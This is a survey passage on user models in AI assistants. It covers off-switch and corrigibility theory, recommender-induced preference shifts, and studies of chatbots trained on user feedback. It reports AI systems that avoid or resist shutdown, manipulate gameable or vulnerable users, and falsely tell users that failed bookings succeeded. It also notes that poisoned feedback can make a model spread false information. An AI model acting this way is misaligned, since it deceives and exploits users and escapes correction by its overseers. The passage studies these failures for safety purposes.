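Users can correct a wrong model only if the system lets them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, argue that uncertainty about what people want gives a system a reason to do so. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The plan has a value *U* to the human, which the robot does not know, and switching off is worth 0. If π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

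$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

A rational human stops the plan exactly when *U* is negative. Waiting is then never worse than acting, and it is better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose an assistant plans to delete rows that look like duplicates. The deletion is worth 10 if the user wants it and −20 if the user needs the rows. The last column of the table allows for users who sometimes approve a bad deletion or stop a good one.

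| Assistant's probability that the user wants the deletion | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a user who never errs | Waiting is better if the user errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% of the time |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% of the time |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Never |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a system should sometimes ignore the human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They found that a system with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, particularly when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff between deference and usefulness, since a robot that is too unsure will keep waiting for approval.

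In this game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. They left wrong models to later work. The filtering example shows why wrong models matter, since a missing hypothesis made the program 98% sure of a goal the user didn't have. An assistant that confident has no reason to wait for a user who errs one time in 20.

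Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives orders and infers the preferences behind them. If its model is right, the robot can do better than one that always obeys, because it can recognise some orders as mistakes. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features people cared about obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, if a program's model includes users' preference for speed but not their wish to keep a record of changes, an order to use a slower method that keeps a record looks like a mistake. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few.

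*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example where the error is in the system's code. The system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the rest. The human knows which case it is and gives orders accordingly. But one system in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it values the bad outcome at 54. In the 5% of runs that combine this error with the bad case, the system ignores the human's orders and loses 50. These losses lower the average by 2.5, and the other runs can raise it by at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

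Adding an off switch makes no difference if the faulty system can choose whether to obey it. If programmers force the system to shut down on command, the human can earn 0.9 on average. But a faulty system will avoid situations in which the human can use the switch, if it can. Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't solve the problem either, because a large enough reward makes even a working system switch itself off.

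Carey objects that the theorems about obedience assume the system's probabilities are correct. To accept correction of every possible error, the system would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, which is impractical. Carey prefers a small shutdown module whose code programmers can verify, and a system with no incentive to remove or avoid it.

Several later papers still defend uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human makes mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The proof assumes that the human and the robot know the same prior, which the paper says is unlikely in practice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues that safety requires uncertainty, and treats shutdown as a special case of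 the assistance game. These arguments are compatible with Carey's. Uncertainty may be necessary for a system to accept correction but not enough, because a system can be uncertain between two goals and still give no weight to the user's real one.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons a system might not defer. It may not value learning, or it may value learning but not be certain that it will learn people's real preferences. Some behaviour models also limit what a user can teach, as the ordinary learner's model did in the block-stacking example. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove more generally that if every good action for the user's goal is also good for another goal, no single action can make such a learner certain of the user's goal, even if it assumes the user is perfectly rational.

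A system may also have good reason not to defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting files that works on only one of two versions of an operating system. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and the user knows which version is running. Under the best joint plan, the assistant may sometimes run the code without asking, even if the user is perfectly rational. In the published version, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) add that limited communication between the two can make the assistant defer less.

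All of this work is theory or simulation. For an everyday assistant, the safest conclusion is that the stop button should work regardless of the user model's output. This rule has little downside, since stopping a spreadsheet assistant by mistake usually wastes only a few seconds.

### Measured harm from a wrong behaviour model

Many social media feeds rank posts by predicted clicks, replies and other engagement, and so treat engagement as a sign of what people value. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli and other researchers, compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. Participants answered questions about posts from their personalised feeds and posts they would have seen in a chronological feed.

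Twitter's ranking favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Participants said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose. People may click on things they would rather not see, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content. This explanation is more likely than a shortage of data, because Twitter had an enormous amount of data on clicks.

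Ranking posts by participants' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts from their own side. People may approve of posts because they agree with them, so a system that uses stated preferences also needs a behaviour model. The audit measured reactions to individual posts, so it provides weaker evidence about lasting effects on users.

### Noticing that the model does not fit

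If a user makes a choice that has zero probability under the model, the model is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot then switch to a safe default. A Boltzmann model gives every choice a nonzero probability, so its designer must decide how improbable a series of actions has to be before the program stops relying on the model. In the filtering example, a limit of one in 10,000 would have stopped the program from opening the chart dialog.

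Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders. For each order, it also checks whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. If the robot's model has the right features, its choice should nearly always match the order. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing features, so the robot goes on obeying. In simulations, the check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise.

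This check can miss an error in how the program records actions. Carey describes a system that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. In a spreadsheet, a program might record hiding a column and deleting it as the same command. It would predict the user's commands perfectly throughout the trial, then delete columns that the user wanted to hide.

A program can also look for gaps in what people have shown it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup, and the demonstrations would look the same either way.

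The method compares how much each feature varies in the demonstrations with how much it varies in two sets of simulations, one where a program tries to control the feature and one where it doesn't. If the distance from the laptop varies as it does in the uncontrolled simulations, the robot reports uncertainty about how to handle that distance and requests more demonstrations. In a simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, targeted requests helped the robot recover people's preferences better than random requests or unguided extra demonstrations. But the robot can request help only with features on its list, so it would miss a concern that nobody had included.

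Users may also leave out a requirement because they think it goes without saying. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum and expects to pass certain landmarks. The tourist doesn't know about the metro, so they don't think to ask for a route above ground. The method finds the places that every route would pass through on the user's possible maps of the city. If the assistant's own plan cannot include them all, the assistant asks which ones matter, using as few questions as possible. The method assumes that people can recognise an unstated requirement when asked about it, which is easier than listing every requirement in advance.

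### Undoing actions and correcting the model

No check catches every error, so it also helps if users can reverse what the system does. In the duplicate-rows example, the assistant might be 98% sure that the user wants the deletion when the real chance is 26%. Acting then loses 12.2 on average. If the user can restore the rows with one click, so that a mistake is worth −1 instead of −20, acting gains 1.9 on average even though the model is just as wrong. But if the user notices only half of the mistaken deletions, and the rest are still worth −20, acting loses 5.2 on average. An undo button therefore works best when the assistant also shows what it has changed.

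Reversing an action does not correct the estimate that led to it, so the program may repeat the mistake. Suppose the user in the filtering example tells the program that they don't want a chart. If the program considers only charts and formatting, and assumes that someone who doesn't want a chart is 20 times as likely to say this as someone who does, its estimate that the user wants a chart falls from 98% to 74%, which is still high enough to open the chart dialog. After 20 visits to the Data menu, the estimate would stay above 99% despite the denial.

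A program should usually accept what a user says about their current goal, even if it had inferred something else. It has more reason to weigh the user's word against other evidence when they describe their own skill, since people can misjudge their ability. The program also has to save the user's correction, or it will draw the same wrong conclusion from the same activity the next day.

Users can correct only what they can see, so it helps to show them the user model, as the chatbot dashboard did. But a correction can change the display without changing the answers, as happened with Choi and colleagues' single-layer decoder. Designers should therefore check whether a correction changes the system's later behaviour as well as the display.

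## When acting on the model changes the user

An adaptive system acts on its estimate of the user, and its actions change what the user sees, what they do and sometimes what they want. The system then uses the changed behaviour as new evidence. More evidence therefore may not make the estimate more accurate, as it does with a thermometer, which barely affects the room it measures. Over months of use, the system can even change the user enough to make a wrong estimate correct.

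### How a wrong guess can come true

Suppose a news app shows a reader 100 articles a day about cycling and cooking. The reader likes both topics equally and clicks on 10% of the articles about each. On the first day the app shows 50 of each, and by chance the reader clicks on six about cycling and four about cooking. From then on, the app divides the articles in proportion to the clicks.

| Stage | Shown (cycling / cooking) | Chance of a click | Clicks per day | Cycling's share of clicks |
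|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 50 / 50 | 10% / 10% | 6 / 4, by chance | 60% |
| Following weeks | 60 / 40 | 10% / 10% | 6 / 4 | 60% |
| After the reader's interests shift | 60 / 40 | 12% / 8% | 7.2 / 3.2 | 69% |
| After the app adjusts again | 69 / 31 | 12% / 8% | 8.3 / 2.5 | 77% |

In the second row, cycling gets more clicks only because the app shows more of it. If the app only counts clicks, the extra clicks will appear to confirm its model of the user. Dividing clicks by articles shown gives a rate of 10% for both topics, which allows the app to correct the model.

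In the third row, weeks of reading about cycling have made the reader keener on it and less interested in cooking. Dividing by articles shown no longer helps, because the rates really differ. The app's first guess is now correct, but only because the app acted on it. To detect its own influence, the app would need to compare this reader with similar people whose feeds it had not skewed.

Total clicks also rise, from 10 a day to 10.4 and then 10.8. An app that learns by trial and error to maximise clicks could therefore learn to narrow people's interests, although nobody designed it to.

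### Predicting how a recommender will change people

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that designers predict how a new recommender will change users' preferences before they release it. Their method trains a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The network estimates a user's preferences from their history, and an assumed model of behaviour predicts a choice from those preferences. The program adds that choice to the history and repeats the process to simulate how the user's preferences would change under a recommender they have never used.

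A designer also needs some standard for deciding which changes are suspicious. Carroll and colleagues compare the predicted preferences with two others: the preferences the user started with, and those they would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random. They call the second kind of change "natural preference shifts". Their penalised recommender maximises the expected total of

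$$x_t \cdot u_t \;+\; x_t \cdot u_0 \;+\; x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}$$

Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub> describes the item the user chooses at step *t*, and each *u* is a set of preferences. A larger product of *x*<sub>*t*</sub> and *u* means the item matches those preferences better. The first term is ordinary engagement, and the other two reward items that the user would also have valued without the recommender's influence.

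The researchers tested the method on simulated users who chose more predictably when they held certain preferences. A recommender could therefore get more engagement by moving people towards those preferences. The table shows total scores.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under starting preferences | Value under random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
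| Plans many steps ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty got the most engagement, but from items its users would initially have considered worthless. Carroll and colleagues describe the engagement lost to the penalty as slight, though it is about 30%. The improvement in the other two columns is less surprising, because training rewarded exactly those scores.

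The method's predictions were least accurate for the unpenalised recommender, where accuracy mattered most. When the researchers trained recommenders entirely on users simulated by the neural network, the network estimated a combined score of 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender, whose true score was 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalised one, whose true score was 15.52. The estimates ranked the two correctly but greatly understated how bad the unpenalised one was.

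All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the test to reward manipulation. A random feed is also a questionable standard, because someone who discovers a love of chess through good recommendations has departed from it as much as someone who develops a gambling habit. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will discourage some harmless changes.

### Which self should count

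Suppose Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask whether the assistant should follow her earlier or her later preferences. The assistant can also influence what she wants. If its training rewards her later satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about health rather than encourage her to eat well.

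Their model adds a changeable state of mind, θ, to the usual description of a decision problem. It covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including beliefs and moods. The system's total score is

$$U = \sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where *R*<sub>θ</sub> is the value that a person in state of mind θ gives to the system's action *a*<sub>*t*</sub> and its result. The designer must decide which θ does the scoring at each step.

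In one example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates this influence at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further step at +100. If we score each step by Bob's preferences at the time, *n* steps are worth −100 + 100(*n* − 1). The total reaches 100 after three steps, which is better than leaving him alone. If we score every step by his initial preferences, the recommender leaves him alone. But if Bob already believed the theories at the start, the recommender following this second rule would draw him back into them whenever he began to have doubts.

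Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each.

| What the system maximises | Flaw |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction as the person judges it at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction as the person judges it at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
| Satisfaction by the person's starting preferences | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
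| Satisfaction by the preferences they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still influence them |
| Satisfaction at each moment, using only actions that leave the natural course of preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Immediate satisfaction, with no planning ahead | Makes the system less capable and still permits quick forms of influence |
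| Satisfaction by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to choose, and can still lead the person away from those preferences |
| An outcome that every possible self considers at least as good as having no system | Often permits only inaction |

Judging a system by the user's starting preferences can leave the user worse off, even though the system then gains nothing by changing what the user wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. The system would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

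Limiting how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem either. Converting Bob benefits the system only from the third step, so a shorter horizon prevents it. But clickbait gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, so a system with a short horizon uses it, while one with a longer horizon may not.

The last objective in the table requires, for every state of mind θ the person could reach,

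$$EU_\theta(\text{system}) \ge EU_\theta(\text{inaction})$$

This permits teaching or therapy that all of the person's possible selves would welcome, but it permits no influence on Bob, because his original self objects to being influenced at all.

These difficulties remain even if the designer knows all the person's preferences and how each action would change them. The numbers alone aren't enough to judge whether the influence is acceptable. If we replace the conspiracy theories with exercise, which a reluctant beginner dislikes and later loves, the same −100 and +100 describe influence that many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless point out that people help one another acceptably without a general theory of changing selves, and think AI assistants might too.

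### Training that finds the easiest users to influence

Training a chatbot on its users' ratings can reward it for influencing the people who give them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with ordinary safety training, and had language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if real users had given them a thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had been given a thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

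When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged addictions, agreed with extreme political views, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

In a follow-up experiment, only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. In therapy-style conversations, these users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while still giving the others appropriate advice.

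The threshold formula from the section on when to act helps explain this. Suppose encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 5. Encouragement then raises the expected rating only if the probability that the user is gameable is above 5/(5 + 3), or 0.625. With a prior of 2%, the chatbot needs a clue over 80 times as common among gameable users as among others to pass that threshold. The profiles supplied a very strong clue, and a product that stores notes about its users might do the same. Better inference about users lets the chatbot gain higher ratings from harmful encouragement here, because it maximises the user's rating instead of the user's benefit.

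The clue can be something that doesn't look like a weakness. In another test, gameable users differed from the rest only in preferring red to blue, and the chatbot learned to target them. In a third test, both groups started conversations identically, so only their later messages could reveal the difference. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Half the users in this test were gameable, so it doesn't show that the chatbot could pick them out from conversation alone if they made up only 2% of users.

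Williams and colleagues tried adding standard safety examples to the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking customers out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

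Ordinary tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. A test that averages over typical prompts will rarely include the few users whom the chatbot treats differently.

The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers chose what those users would reward. They argue that the result still matters as long as a small minority of real people give similar feedback.

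### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

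This shows that the ratings would reward the behaviour, but not that training on ratings caused it, since users often asked for the verdicts and scripts that the researchers found worrying. Waiting for users to reconsider may not help much. Some people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, but most of those who had acted on false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

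Users' ratings of an assistant can also fail to show that it influenced them. In an experiment reported in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an assistant that used personal context moved people's rankings closer to its own, with no detectable change in how they rated the assistant.

A chatbot can target vulnerable people without any training on their feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models the role of a company's assistant. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then told it to promote the other. In one case, a customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model always recommended the refund when it had no sales goal, but when told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

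Twelve of the models used customers' distress or money troubles in this way. In the nine open models, mentioning money trouble raised the rate of such replies by 10.4 percentage points more than saying money was no issue, and the figure for distress was 6.7 points. Customers who said they knew little about the subject fared slightly better than those who claimed to understand it. Two GPT models showed no significant targeting of vulnerable customers, and one of them, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never promoted the company's option, so developers can prevent this behaviour. The customers' messages were artificial, and Jiang and colleagues did not test whether real people would follow the advice. They cite an experiment in which advisers with a hidden objective made people much more likely to choose the worse option, yet people still rated the advisers as helpful.

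### Users who steer the system

Users who know that a system is learning from them may also change their behavior to influence what it infers. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and included 657 in the analysis. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so any difference between groups had to come from what participants believed about the player.

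Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the rest thought the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, the researchers told some people that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. Those told about likes and dislikes used the buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, skipped more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song.

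Participants may partly have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because expecting recommendations also increased clicks on controls that the instructions never mentioned. But the study found no clear sign that the information about likes and listening time mattered more to participants who expected recommendations, as it should have if people changed their behaviour only to get better ones.

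In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did such things on the platforms they used. Some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it, and others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

Such habits make the behaviour model wrong. Suppose a listener is equally likely to like or dislike a song, and people skip 80% of songs they dislike and 10% of those they like. A skip then means an 89% chance that the listener dislikes the song. If this listener instead skips 60% of the songs they like, to avoid hearing too many similar ones, the true chance is only 57%. This listener knows what they want and is planning ahead, unlike users with the inconsistent preferences that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

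A platform can't permanently fix the problem by measuring how often people do this. If it changes its algorithm and users notice, they will change their behaviour again, so data collected under the old algorithm may not predict responses to the new one. The block-stacking robot in an earlier section benefited from deliberate signals only because it and its user interpreted them the same way.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary user accounts can be enough to make a language model give other people false information.

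### Harmful influence, teaching and persuasion

Teachers and therapists try to change the people they work with, so a change in the user is not in itself a sign of harm. Researchers have proposed several ways to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

Jiang and colleagues judge influence by how it works, counting a reply as exploitative if it uses the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option, decide at once or stop asking others. Expressing sympathy or explaining the costs does not count. A judge needs only the conversation to apply this test, which makes it practical, but a reply can also mislead by presenting true facts selectively. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measures both the manipulative behaviour and its effects on people, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries.

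Sharma and colleagues judge influence by its result, and consider it harmful if it leaves people with less accurate beliefs, value judgements that are not their own, or actions that conflict with their values. By this standard, deferring to an adviser is not harmful in itself, and neither is forgetting how to navigate by the stars once you have GPS. But applying the standard requires deciding which values are really the person's own, which is difficult if the system helped to form them.

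*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that it matters why a preference changed. A preference that people form after considering all the information may deserve more weight than one they held before. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring and limiting the effects of AI systems on how preferences develop over time, for groups as well as individuals.

These standards can give conflicting judgments of ordinary help. The table applies four of them to a tutor that withholds answers from an impatient learner who had asked to learn, and to a spreadsheet assistant that does every task until the user no longer wants to learn the software.

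| Standard | Tutor | Spreadsheet assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible self prefers it to no system | Fails if the impatient learner would rather have no tutor | Fails if the user originally wanted to learn |
| It does not exploit a weakness | Passes | Probably passes, since it puts no pressure on the user |
| Beliefs stay accurate, and judgements and actions fit the person's values | Passes if learning matters to the learner | Passes if learning the software never mattered much to the user |
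| The change comes from considering relevant information | Passes if the learner sees the progress and comes to value it | Fails, since the change comes from habit |

The tutor could ask at the start whether to keep withholding answers if the learner becomes impatient. The learner's consent would make withholding them easier to defend, but it would also let the learner's earlier self overrule the later one, as Alice's did when she told her assistant to refuse fast food. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that their model cannot directly represent such wishes about how one's own preferences should change.
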